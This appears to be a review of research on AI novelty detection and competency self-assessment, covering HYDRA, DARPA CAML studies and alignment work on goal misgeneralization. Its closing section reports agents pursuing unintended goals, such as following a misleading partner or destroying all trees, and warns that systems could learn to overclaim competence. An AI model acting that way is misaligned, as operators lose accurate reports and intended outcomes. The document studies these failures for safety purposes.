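Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues tested HYDRA, the planner that repairs its own model, on a similar mission in their 2024 conference paper, *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World*. Aircraft had to destroy a radar station defended by missiles. The researchers compared HYDRA with the same planner without novelty detection or repair. In each series of 20 battles, a change appeared at a random point and remained.

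The table shows results from the more realistic of two simulators. Chao and colleagues do not state how many series they ran, but the percentages fit one series for each type of change, and the numbers of battles in the second column are inferred from that.

| Change | Battles before / after change | Target destroyed after change, baseline / HYDRA | Aircraft survived after change, baseline / HYDRA | HYDRA's false alarms before change |
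|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected site near target | 1 / 19 | 0% / 5% | 0% / 100% | 0% |
| Longer missile range | 9 / 11 | 0% / 9% | 0% / 64% | 22% |
| Harder target | 6 / 14 | 0% / 64% | 100% / 93% | 17% |
| Severe weather | 3 / 17 | 0% / 71% | 100% / 100% | 0% |

HYDRA did much better than the baseline against the harder target and severe weather. When a protected site appeared, HYDRA destroyed it once and then aborted, while the baseline destroyed it in every battle. Against the longer-range missiles, HYDRA saved most of its aircraft but almost never completed the mission.

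Chao and colleagues reported these rates separately instead of using the three-level score, but their table shows that the score could have been misleading. The baseline never detected a change. After the target became harder or the weather worsened, it never destroyed the target or lost an aircraft. If it kept within the time limit, it would have earned 0.5 in each of those battles, the score meant to indicate correct detection. HYDRA would have averaged about 0.4 at most against the longer-range missiles, less than an agent that always stayed away.

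In the normal battles before the change, the baseline destroyed the target every time, while HYDRA succeeded 78 percent of the time in one series and 83 percent in another. In both series, HYDRA's failure rate equaled its false-alarm rate. Chao and colleagues say that HYDRA's model did not yet cover all the randomness of the more realistic simulator.

HYDRA's list of possible repairs for this mission covered bad-weather zones, no-fly zones, protected sites near targets, the range of enemy missiles and the strength of enemy equipment. All four changes in the table match an entry on this list. Four of the seven authors had also helped write the description of Scenario Zero. SAIL-ON's firewall does not seem to have applied here, although Chao and colleagues say that HYDRA had no advance knowledge of the changes.

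The second, less random simulator also included changes without a matching entry. When new enemy fighters appeared or existing ones changed their patrol area, HYDRA concluded that the missiles had gained range. It moved the route away from the missiles, and the new route happened to avoid the fighters too. HYDRA destroyed the target in every later battle, but the reported aircraft survival rate was only 50 percent. An officer who relied on its explanation would have looked for a new missile and overlooked the fighters.

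HYDRA also learned only after a battle had ended, when it compared the final positions and condition of the aircraft and other entities with its prediction. In the simpler simulator, the search for a repair took between 7 and 74 seconds, and most changes needed one repair. Severe weather needed three, because HYDRA could not tell from a failed flight where along the route the storm was. HYDRA therefore had to fly at least one battle with an outdated model. In the simulator, that meant a lost aircraft or a destroyed building, but the protected sites in Scenario Zero represent places such as towns and embassies.

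Comparing only the end of each battle also hides near misses. Aircraft sometimes entered missile range and escaped by chance, leaving a final state that looked normal. *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024), a review of progress since 2016, lists near-miss detection as a separate topic alongside anomaly detection. A military system would need it because a near miss is likely to be the least harmful warning it gets.

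Chao and colleagues' results support the claim that HYDRA, a planner built for games, can work in a noisy military simulator and recover from some changes that its designers had made it able to represent. This is narrower than their description of the work as a significant advance toward deploying AI in dynamic real-world settings. They tested one mission with 20 battles per change, which is too little to estimate how often HYDRA would fail. The enemy did not respond to HYDRA's new tactics, and each change stayed in place, as in the games.

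The simulator also gave the planner most of the information that the image and video systems struggled to produce. A surveillance drone supplied the positions and types of the enemy equipment at the start of each battle, and a news report announced the destruction of a protected site. In a real operation, some of this information would have to come from cameras and other sensors. If a detector misclassified a new launcher as a familiar one, HYDRA would start with a wrong model and might detect the error only after losing an aircraft.

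## Experiments with machines that predict their own performance

HYDRA could correct its model only after a battle, whereas CAML's systems were supposed to warn their operators before starting a task.

It is not always clear which published work the program paid for. Of the main technical papers, only one, from BAE Systems, names CAML in its acknowledgments. Papers from SRI International, the University of Colorado Boulder and the University of Texas at Austin (UT Austin) acknowledge DARPA and list contract numbers but do not name the program. SRI won a CAML contract in 2019, and UT Austin's *New DARPA Project on Competency-Aware Machine Learning* announced work on the same subject as the UT Austin papers. CAML probably paid for the Colorado work too, because the Colorado contract number comes directly after UT Austin's.

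### Forecasting success by simulation

One way to find out whether a robot can do a task is to let it try 100 times and count the successes. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), in *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, replaced the real attempts with simulated ones:

1. The researchers record the robot taking random actions, so the recordings do not depend on any particular task.
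2. They train a neural network, called a world model, to predict how the robot and its surroundings change after each action. The network has a memory of earlier steps and a random element, so it can generate many different futures from the same starting point.
3. The agent observes the real starting state once. The world model then generates every later state, while the agent's planner chooses the actions.
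4. The agent repeats the simulation many times and counts the runs that meet the user's definition of success.

In one test, a simulated two-part arm had to push a ball to a target. The method produced the statement "83% confidence in ball reaching target within 15 seconds." It could also use the same simulated runs to estimate other probabilities, such as the 4 percent chance that the ball would move faster than 0.8 meters per second.

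Acharya and colleagues checked the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the mean squared error of a probability forecast:

Brier score = (1 / *N*) × Σ (*f_n* − *o_n*)²

Here *f_n* is the forecast probability of success in case *n*, and *o_n* is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always gives a probability of 0.5 scores 0.25. If a forecaster only gives probabilities of 0 or 1, its Brier score is the proportion of forecasts that were wrong.

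The researchers compared their world model with two simpler ones. One had a random element but no memory, and the other had a memory but always predicted a single future. They made 1,000 forecasts in CartPole, the pole-balancing problem, and 1,000 with the arm. In some tests they added noise to the actions, and in others they varied the arm's strength without giving the world model this information.

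| Test | Memory and randomness | Randomness only | Memory only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, no noise | 0.118 | 0.123 | 0.139 |
| CartPole, noise | 0.175 | 0.313 | 0.485 |
| Arm, no noise | 0.084 | 0.246 | 0.139 |
| Arm, noise | 0.119 | 0.140 | 0.206 |
| Arm, hidden changes in strength | 0.060 | 0.211 | 0.141 |

The full world model had the best score in every test, although its lead was small in CartPole without noise. In CartPole with noise, the model that predicted a single future was wrong in 48.5 percent of its forecasts, so an operator would have done better to assume a 50 percent chance of success. Scores in different rows are not directly comparable, because a task that almost always succeeds is easier to forecast than one that succeeds half the time.

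These tests included randomness and missing information, but so did the recordings the researchers used to train the world model. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only this kind of uncertainty, called aleatoric, which more training data cannot remove, and not epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned.

### When conditions change but the world model does not

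Suppose an agent simulates a task 1,000 times, succeeds in 830 runs and correctly reports a 0.83 chance of success. Then conditions change and the true chance falls to 0.40, but the agent's world model stays the same. When the agent runs its simulation again, it still reports about 0.83.

If *q* is the true chance of success and *f* is the forecast, the expected Brier score is:

*q* × (1 − *f*)² + (1 − *q*) × *f*²

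This gives the following scores:

- Before the change, the agent's score is 0.83 × 0.17² + 0.17 × 0.83², or about 0.14.
- After the change, it is 0.40 × 0.17² + 0.60 × 0.83², or about 0.42.
- A forecaster who knew about the change and reported 0.40 would score 0.40 × 0.60² + 0.60 × 0.40², or 0.24.

The agent's forecast is now much worse than a constant forecast of 0.5. The expected score also equals *q*(1 − *q*) + (*f* − *q*)². The first term reflects luck, which no forecaster can remove, and the second is the penalty for reporting the wrong probability, which here is 0.43², or about 0.18.

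Running more simulations would make the reported estimate more precise but no more accurate. With 1,000 runs, the margin of error from chance is about 2 percentage points either way. A million runs would shrink it to less than a tenth of a point, but the estimate would still be close to 0.83.

The agent could discover the error by comparing its forecasts with real results. If the true chance of success were 0.83, the chance of two or fewer successes in five attempts would be under 4 percent, so such a result would be good evidence that the forecast was wrong. But by then the agent would have failed at least three times, and the operator wanted the forecast to avoid such failures.

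*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) argues that an agent's confidence does not show whether its self-assessment is valid. It compares the problem to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overrate themselves. Even if a user sets the standard for success, the agent still measures itself against that standard with data that come largely from its own version of the task.

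One possible safeguard is to train several world models and check whether they agree. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Competency Assessment of Autonomous Agents*, did this with the arm and the ball. They measured uncertainty in bits of entropy, where a higher number means the possible outcomes are more spread out:

epistemic uncertainty = entropy of the combined forecast − average entropy of the individual forecasts

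If every model predicts the same spread of outcomes, the two terms are equal and the epistemic uncertainty is zero. If each model confidently predicts something different, the combined forecast is much more spread out than the individual ones.

| Condition | Aleatoric uncertainty (bits) | Epistemic uncertainty (bits) | Forecast chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, no noise | 0.129 | 0.376 | 99.6% |
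| Familiar, noise | 0.286 | 0.508 | 75.2% |
| Starting states outside the training range | 0.153 | 0.690 | 84.3% |

The models disagreed most about the unfamiliar starting states, as they should. But the agent still forecast a higher chance of success there than in the noisy condition, which its models had trained on. An operator who saw only the forecasts would therefore prefer the unfamiliar task. The researchers did not report how often the arm actually succeeded, so it is unclear whether the 84.3 percent forecast was too high. The result supports giving the operator both the forecast and the epistemic uncertainty, although the paper has no rule for how much high uncertainty should reduce trust in the forecast.

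This check works only if the unfamiliar condition shows up in the models' inputs. If a joint loosens but the starting position looks normal, every model gets a familiar input, and they may all make the same wrong forecast.

The agent can look for such problems while it works. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, built an agent that compares each observation with the forecast it made before starting. The comparison uses the surprise index, which adds up the probabilities of all outcomes less likely than the one observed. For example, suppose a delivery robot forecasts these probabilities for the number of craters it will see at some point on its route:

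| Craters in view | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast probability | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

If the robot sees two craters, the index is 0.06 + 0.02, or 0.08. If it sees three, the index is 0.02. The researchers set the threshold at 0.05, so the robot would continue after seeing two craters. After seeing three, it would simulate the rest of the task from its current position and report a new level of confidence. Even with a correct forecast, it would see three or four craters 8 percent of the time and reassess unnecessarily. Reassessing takes only computing time, so false alarms matter less here than in a system that stops whenever it detects something unusual.

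In the experiment, the robot had to deliver cargo to one of three places on a 50-by-50 grid. Craters could damage it, and dust interfered with its sensors. One version chose its destination at random, another chose the one with the highest initial confidence, and a third could reassess its choice on the way. Each version attempted 100 deliveries with a fixed map and 100 in which the obstacles moved after ten steps.

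With the fixed map, the two self-assessing versions performed about equally well, and both made significantly more deliveries than random choice. When the obstacles moved, the version that reassessed did significantly better than the other two. In another test, its confidence rose when the researchers removed obstacles and fell when they added them.

The changes in these experiments suited the method well. The robot's simulator was a copy of the test environment with the correct rules, and only its map was out of date. The robot reassessed its chances when the numbers of craters and dust zones in view differed from its forecast, and these were the things the researchers changed. If a wheel had broken, the counts could have matched the forecast while the robot's real chance of success fell. Conlon and colleagues planned to test the method next on physical robots and with people.

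### Robots that learn when their vision fails

A robot can also learn to predict its failures from its past errors. Rabiee and Biswas (2023), in *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, trained a second neural network to predict where a robot's vision software would make mistakes. This network needs only the camera images and examples of past errors, so it can work with vision software of almost any design.

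The robot collects most of these examples without human labels. It can compare the distances its two cameras estimate with those from a more accurate depth sensor, which may only be available in some places, such as indoors. It can also check its estimates against later images. For example, a corner of a window in one image should appear at a predictable position in the next, after allowing for the robot's movement.

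On a test robot, the network learned to associate errors in distance with reflections, lens glare and dark strips along the bottom of walls. The developers had not listed any of these problems in advance.

Rabiee and Biswas also applied the method to ORB-SLAM, a widely used program that works out a camera's position by following visual landmarks. Their version gives less weight to landmarks that the second network predicts will be unreliable, such as the edge of the robot's own moving shadow. They used data from more than 7 kilometers of driving on a college campus and more than 60 kilometers in a simulator, and held back part of each set for testing.

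| Test | Average distance between tracking failures, original / new | Error in estimated movement, original / new |
|---|---|---|
| Campus | 357 m / 621 m | 9.20% / 5.85% |
| Simulator | 313 m / 450 m | 18.20% / 12.25% |

On KITTI, a standard set of driving videos with few difficult scenes, the two versions had the same average error. In two of the simulated drives, the new version lost track more often because it discarded unreliable landmarks on the asphalt and could not find enough replacements during fast turns. Discarding unreliable input can make performance worse if the system has nothing better to use.

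The campus and simulator tests included the same weather and lighting conditions as the training data. To test an unfamiliar environment, Rabiee and Biswas trained a distance-estimating network and its error predictor in a simulated city, then tested them in a simulated residential neighborhood. The error predictor's average recall fell from 0.87 to 0.82. A predictor that never predicts an error would score 0.50. The average recall of an ensemble of three distance-estimating networks fell less, from 0.85 to 0.83, but the ensemble took 245 milliseconds per image, compared with 17 for the error predictor.

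The losses are fairly small, though the two environments came from the same simulator. Rabiee and Biswas expect the error predictor to avoid some of the main network's mistakes because its task is easier. It is easier, for instance, to recognize that an image is too dark to judge distance than to judge distance in the dark. Their argument is persuasive when an image lacks information, but less so when an unfamiliar scene looks clear and the main network misreads it.

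In *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021), Rabiee, Basich and colleagues used the same idea to help a robot choose its route. The robot has a map of connected locations, with an estimated chance of failure on each connection. While it drives, one network examines together all the parts of the image where the vision software is likely to make an error, and another examines each part separately. The system predicts a failure only if both networks find evidence of one.

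The robot then updates its estimate for that connection using log odds, the logarithm of the chance of failure divided by the chance of no failure:

new log odds = log odds from the image + old log odds − log odds before the first trip

Suppose the robot starts with a 1 percent chance of failure on a corridor. If the networks estimate a 60 percent chance from the images on its first trip, the formula also gives 60 percent. If they estimate 60 percent again on the second trip, the result rises to 99.6 percent, because the formula treats the two estimates as independent evidence. But the estimates may not be independent if the same shiny floor caused an error both times. The robot could then rate a usable corridor as almost certainly impassable and take a needless detour.

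The researchers compared this method with a robot that counts its failures on each connection and learns to avoid the bad ones. The last column of the table is calculated from their reported numbers and percentages of avoided failures.

| Test | Tasks | Tasks completed, counting / predicting | Failures not avoided, counting / predicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated town | 100 | 83% / 97% | 17 / 3 |
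| Physical robot in a maze | 11 | 73% / 100% | 4 / 0 |
| Physical robot on a building floor | 20 | 80% / 100% | 4 / 0 |

A robot that predicts its failures can avoid a place before it ever fails there, while one that counts failures has to fail there first. This matters when a failure means a collision. All of the tests took place in environments the robot had not seen in training, so the results are stronger evidence than tests on familiar routes would be.

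The physical tests were small. The robot completed all 31 tasks, but even if the tasks were independent, its true failure rate could be as high as about 9 percent. In the simulated town, the system correctly predicted more than 70 percent of each type of failure. Most of its errors involved causes that looked very different from those in its training data, so it could recognize familiar hazards in new places but was less reliable with new kinds of hazards.

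### Which conditions cause failure

Route-planning software can use a failure probability directly, but a person deciding where to send a vehicle also needs to know what makes it fail. In *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability*, Planer and Sierchio (2022) tried to find what causes failures in a neural network that estimates the distance to obstacles for a simulated self-driving car. The car has to maneuver if an obstacle is within 8 meters. BAE Systems generated 80,000 images in conditions that included rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained the network on half of them.

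Their system, which the CAML program paid for, analyzes the network's behavior as follows:

1. It records how accurate the network is on each image and which parts of the network are active. It treats a group of similar activity patterns as a "strategy."
2. It sorts the images into conditions with a hierarchical Dirichlet process, a statistical method often used to find topics in collections of documents. The sorting takes accuracy and strategy into account, so the conditions reflect differences in performance as well as appearance.
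3. Two further models use these conditions to predict how accurate the network will be on a new image and which strategy it will use.

Predicting the network's strategy provides another warning. Suppose the network normally uses strategy 1 in the dark and strategy 8 only in sunshine. If it uses strategy 8 at night, it is probably treating the scene inappropriately, even if the system has no direct measure of its accuracy there.

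CAML asked its teams to specify measures for checking self-assessments. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* describes four, and Planer and Sierchio report results from the program's second year for three of them.

| Measure | What it checks | BAE Systems' result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Whether the system has found everything that affects competence | Over 95% |
| Correctness | Whether it has identified the effect of each influence | 90% when predicting one strategy, 100% when predicting a range of likely strategies |
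| Fidelity | Whether it predicts the level of competence accurately | 80% with a simple summary of conditions, 99% with the full set |
| Reliability | Whether the agent maintains the stated level of competence | No figure |

The fidelity results suggest a tradeoff between simplicity and accuracy. An operator could understand and remember a summary based on a few combinations of conditions, but it was much less accurate than the full statistical description. An operator who is told "performance is poor in the dark" may be getting the less accurate version.

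These percentages are hard to judge. Planer and Sierchio calculated fidelity with the Brier score, for which lower is better, but do not explain how they turned it into a percentage. If they subtracted it from 1, then 80 percent corresponds to a Brier score of 0.20, only a little better than the 0.25 from always giving a probability of 0.5. A fidelity of 99 percent would correspond to 0.01, which is possible only if the network almost always succeeds or almost always fails in each condition, and that is unlikely on real roads.

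The paper also seems to make a mistake in describing reliability. Its example requires the network to detect 99 percent of obstacles in time in sunny weather. The paper describes the system as suggesting an alternative when the network's chance of failure is above 99 percent, but to meet the requirement, the system would need to do so when that chance is above 1 percent.

The simulator made coverage easier to measure because its developers knew which conditions they had created. On a real road, nobody has a complete list of the conditions that affect the network, so nobody can calculate what share of them the system has found. Planer and Sierchio did not test conditions that were absent from the simulated data, such as smoke or flooding.

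BAE Systems employees also carried out the evaluation. The other teams chose their own tests too, and none reported scores on all four measures. Without a published independent evaluation like SAIL-ON's, the methods can't be ranked.

### Describing behavior instead of giving a probability

SRI tried to give operators a fuller description of an agent's abilities. Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio (2022), in *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that had learned to perform a combat task in the video game StarCraft II. The agent had to destroy an enemy command center, and it could gain tanks or aircraft by capturing other buildings first.

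In 1,000 games, the agent destroyed the command center 36 percent of the time, lost all its units 25 percent of the time and ran out of time in the other 39 percent. The researchers wanted to find out which situations lay behind these averages. They measured five aspects of the agent's behavior at each step, which they called dimensions of "interestingness":

- *Value*: how much future reward the agent expects.
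- *Confidence*: how strongly it favors some actions over others.
- *Goal conduciveness*: how fast the expected reward is rising or falling.
- *Incongruity*: the difference between the reward it expected and what it then received or came to expect.
- *Riskiness*: in this version, the gap in probability between its two most likely actions.

The confidence measure is:

confidence = 1 − 2 × (entropy of the action probabilities / maximum possible entropy)

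An agent choosing between two actions has a confidence of −1 if it gives each a probability of 50 percent, only about 0.06 if the probabilities are 90 and 10 percent, and 1 if it chooses one with certainty. The measure describes how decisive the agent is, so an agent that always makes the same bad move has the highest possible confidence.

The researchers then used an algorithm to group games in which the five measures followed similar patterns, without using information about the units or the result. The seven resulting groups corresponded to recognizable situations. In one, infantry captured a building that provided aircraft, and the agent used the aircraft to destroy the command center. The average value in this group was 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. In three others, the agent gained tanks but mostly wandered around, and the average values ranged from −0.71 to −0.65.

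An operator can learn little about a particular game from a success rate of 36 percent, but this analysis shows that the agent is much better at using aircraft than tanks. An operator could send it on missions with aircraft, and its developers could give it more practice with tanks. However, the researchers had to examine the games in each group to write these descriptions. The software found the patterns but did not produce the plain-language "competency statements" that DARPA had asked for.

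Sequeira and colleagues also trained models to identify which features of the game influenced each measure. In one game, for example, the agent's confidence in using its aircraft fell suddenly, and the analysis linked the drop to the aircraft turning away from the command center to help ground units. Such explanations could help a developer find weaknesses. The test of these models was probably too easy, because the researchers split individual moments at random into training and test sets, so moments from the same game, which can be almost identical, could appear in both.

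Incongruity stayed close to zero in most games, which suggests that the agent met few surprises. The experiment therefore does not show whether the measures would reveal a new kind of enemy or a change in the rules. A later toolkit, *IxDRL* (2023), added measures of randomness and familiarity, and familiarity is more relevant to that question. The toolkit was meant for experts in reinforcement learning, not the operators CAML was supposed to help.

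### Whether self-assessments help people

Sequeira and colleagues did not test their method with users, but they cite an earlier study in which people watched video clips chosen with a previous set of these measures. In that study, some measures conveyed the agent's abilities better than others, and seeing a variety of clips helped people understand its competence.

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) ran a more direct test online with 155 people aged 23 to 77. Each person guided a simulated robot across a grid to a goal. They could drive it themselves or let it drive, switch between the two at any time, or abandon the task. Debris knocked the robot off course in automatic mode, and a crater ended the task in either mode.

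Before a task, the robot simulated the route 100 times and compared the rewards above zero with those below zero. It then displayed its confidence as one of five labels, from "very bad" to "very good." The formula in the paper cannot produce either of the two lowest labels with the threshold the researchers used, so it probably contains a misprint.

The researchers assigned each person a robot that either drove well or chose half its moves at random, and that gave either its calculated self-assessment or a label picked at random. For comparison, everyone also completed some tasks without any self-assessment.

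Participants started each task with 5 bonus points. They lost all 5 if the robot fell into a crater, 3 if they abandoned the task, and 0.1 for each move they made themselves. When the robot drove, giving up was therefore worthwhile only if its chance of success was below 40 percent.

People who saw calculated self-assessments had significantly fewer failures than people who saw none. Conlon and colleagues call the effect moderate, with a Cramer's V of 0.22 (a measure of the strength of a relationship between categories, from 0 to 1). But the test result (19.8) and number of tasks (904) they report give a V of about 0.15 under the usual formula, which would be a fairly small effect.

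Participants also abandoned more tasks when they saw a self-assessment, so some of the reduction in failures may have come from giving up rather than from reaching the goal more often. That can still be a good result, since losing a robot is usually worse than calling it back. The researchers suggest that the label gave people an idea of how difficult the task was.

How well the robot drove affected people's ratings more than its self-assessment did. People rated the good driver about one standard deviation higher than the bad driver on both reliability and capability. Calculated self-assessments raised both ratings only slightly, and neither increase was statistically significant (*p* = 0.06 for capability and 0.25 for reliability). This doesn't necessarily count against self-assessment, because a robot that correctly reports that it will do badly should reduce trust in its driving.

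The researchers therefore also planned to measure trust by what people did, using the share of moves made by the robot and the person:

control proportion = (robot's moves − person's moves) / (robot's moves + person's moves)

If the robot made 30 moves and the person made 10, the result would be 0.5. Useful self-assessments should raise this number when the robot is likely to succeed and lower it when the robot is likely to fail. Conlon and colleagues conclude that the self-assessments brought people's trust into line with the robot's ability. Their 2023 paper also cites a separate study in which self-assessments led to better choices about when to rely on a robot.

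In their main tests, the researchers compared calculated self-assessments with none at all. They left the random ones out of the analysis of both outcomes and trust ratings, so the most important comparison is missing. Any message about difficulty might make people more careful, whether or not it is accurate. To show that accuracy matters, the researchers would need evidence that calculated self-assessments led to better results than random ones.

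The result is also less statistically certain than it appears. The 155 participants completed 1,237 tasks, about eight each, and the test of outcomes treated every task as independent. But results from the same person are likely to be similar, because some people are more cautious or better at driving than others. A larger trial, or an analysis that allowed for differences between people, would estimate the effect more reliably.

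Eight tasks are also too few to show how trust develops over weeks of working with the same robot. An operator might ignore its warnings after several false alarms, or stop checking its work after a long series of successes. Participants in an online game risked only a few bonus points and did not have to manage other robots or make decisions under fire.

The calculated self-assessments in the study also came from a simulator that had the obstacles' locations. The experiment did not include the situation in the worked example, where a robot reports a high chance of success because it has not detected a change. Testing that case would show whether people notice that the report no longer matches what they see, or keep relying on the robot because it was right before.

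## What alignment researchers want from these abilities

A robot may mistakenly report a high chance of success because it has missed a change. Alignment researchers worry about such mistakes, but also about failures that better detection alone would not prevent. A system might notice that conditions have changed and still use its skills to pursue the wrong goal, or its training might reward it for claiming more competence than it has.

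### Where the aims come from

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), published three years before DARPA announced its programs, Amodei, Olah and colleagues listed "robustness to distributional shift" among five research problems related to accidents. They wanted a system that often performs well in conditions unlike its training and can tell when it is performing badly. Ideally, it would then act conservatively or ask a person for help.

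"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses a cleaning robot as its running example. Harsh products that work on a factory floor could do a lot of damage in an office, and a robot that has never encountered a pet might try to wash one with soap. The paper also describes an agent that overloads a power grid because it wrongly but confidently concludes that a region is short of electricity. An automatic safety check may miss such errors if it also relies on a trained model, because it can fail silently in the same unfamiliar conditions.

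*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) expands on these concerns. It calls for anomaly detectors that warn operators and trigger a fail-safe, with few false alarms so that operators keep paying attention. It also calls for models that can assess their "domain of competence", the set of inputs they can handle, because people who can't tell when to override a model may defer to it too much. The paper puts both aims under "monitoring" and treats getting models to pursue human values as a separate problem, which it calls alignment.

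Goal misgeneralization connects the two problems. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids obstacles to reach a coin, and always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the same game to explain that this can happen even if the designers specify the goal perfectly, since the agent received a reward only for collecting the coin.

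Recent work applies these aims to large language models (LLMs). *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) calls for monitoring them in real time, so that someone can intervene as soon as safety is no longer assured. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) assume that the final stage of an LLM's training always differs somewhat from how the model is used. They build models with several patterns of behavior, each tied to particular tasks, and study which patterns survive further training.

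The broader agendas give the subject varying prominence. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) covers both reliable systems and the risk of losing control of AI. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2025) listed 21 research areas and marked "jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment" as a favorite. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists the science of generalization as relevant to misalignment but leaves it out of the company's approach, on the grounds that such areas are typically not yet mature enough.

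No single agenda sets out all five of the requirements below, but each has an argument in this literature behind it.

### Noticing changes that matter for safety

A change can be dangerous without lowering a system's score. If the cleaning robot's score depends only on clean floors, a pet's arrival may not lower it, and a detector that looks for falling performance would then miss the change.

Amodei and colleagues describe importance weighting, a standard way to estimate performance under new conditions without new labels. It weights each training example *x* by *p\**(*x*) / *p*₀(*x*), where *p*₀ is how common such examples were in training and *p\** is how common they are in use. Suppose 1 percent of a car's 10,000 training images show wet nights, but half of its driving now takes place on wet nights. Each wet-night image gets a weight of 50, so 100 images determine half of the estimate.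 If training included no wet nights, the method cannot estimate performance on them.

The method also assumes that the right answer for a given input stays the same. Amodei and colleagues point out that nobody can test this assumption without labels from the new conditions, so the estimate could be wrong without any sign of it. For example, if a strong detergent is right for one gray floor and harmful to another that looks identical, the robot can't tell from its input which floor it is cleaning.

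In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found a related problem in CoinRun. Letting an agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations consistently improved its results. But when the decision to ask was based on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes. Further analysis suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all. Similarly, Langosco and colleagues had found that the part of their agent that estimated future reward gave nearly the same values whether or not a coin was visible.

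This fits Dietterich and Guyer's finding that image classifiers mainly detect the absence of familiar features. Training didn't reward the CoinRun agent for representing the coin separately, so the agent didn't detect a change when the coin was moved. A safety-relevant detector may therefore need to represent things that the task does not reward.

### Stopping or asking when improvising is dangerous

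*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) argues that some errors are irreparable. For example, a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterward. The paper proposes that agents recognize unfamiliar situations and ask a mentor for help, who can steer them away from harmful actions before they try them.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that shows why learning from mistakes may not be enough. An agent in a simulated world earned a point for every tree it cut down, and it kept learning without ever restarting. The world held at most ten trees, and new ones grew faster when more were standing. By the paper's formula, the chance of a new tree at each step was about 29 percent with nine trees, 9 percent with one, and one in a million with none.

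At first the agent was so bad at cutting trees that any improvement raised its reward. It then became good enough to remove every tree in most of the 256 copies of the world, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave most of the trees standing. When the researchers set the minimum growth rate to zero, the trees never grew back and the agent could not recover. An agent that stopped when trees became unusually scarce would have avoided this, but the experiment did not include that option.

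Asking has drawbacks too. Amodei and colleagues noted that a system may not be able to work out what to ask, and that there may be no time for an answer. A system can also ask too many questions. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), a test of whether agents ask for missing information, scores questions by precision (the share that were useful) and recall (the share of the needed information the agent asked for). An agent that asks 30 questions to obtain three necessary facts has a recall of 100 percent but a precision of 10 percent, so its score under the usual F1 formula, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is 0.18.

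A model that learns to ask for missing information can generalize badly and ask when nothing is missing. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a large language model, ten examples of arithmetic problems in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns. When they gave it a problem with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it tended to ask redundant questions like "What's 6?" before answering.

### Keeping the intended goal

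Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a case in which a system is still capable of achieving the intended goal in a new setting but behaves in a way that fits a different goal. They don't assume that the system represents a goal internally or has desires.

Langosco and colleagues offer a probabilistic version. They compare two explanations of the path an agent takes: that it was pursuing some reward, or that it was following fixed responses to what it observed. If the reward in the new setting is low and

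*p*_agent(path) > *p*_device(path)

holds on average, they call the failure goal misgeneralization. In a simple grid, this test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old position was an agent, and 0.07 for one that mostly moved at random. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

An experiment by Shah and colleagues best shows the danger. An agent had to visit five colored spheres in an order that changed from one episode to the next, with a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, a partner that visited the spheres in the right order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it and remember the order. The agent could therefore handle a new order on its first attempt, which is a fast form of adaptation.

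The researchers then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere. In tests with 100 random seeds, the agent kept following it and accumulated enough penalties to score well below zero, even though it could observe its past rewards. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it lost its abilities, got stuck and did little harm. The agent with the anti-expert did worse because it could still navigate and imitate.

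Ordinary training can leave a wrong goal in place because the situations that would expose it are rare. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this claim in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose a mouse learns to run to the corner of a maze, where the cheese usually is, and the best possible score in each maze is 1. If the cheese is elsewhere in a fraction α of training mazes, always running to the corner lowers the mouse's average score by at most α. Training that stops within ε of the best average score can therefore produce this policy whenever α ≤ ε. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1 percent of mazes, the mouse could score 0 in all of them and still be within 0.01 of the best average.

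Their experiments agreed with the theory. In two kinds of maze, standard training produced the wrong goal until about 10 percent of the training levels distinguished it from the intended one. In a third kind, about 1 percent was enough. Langosco and colleagues had found that placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of CoinRun levels greatly improved the result. The required share seems to depend on the task, so a developer can't rely on one figure.

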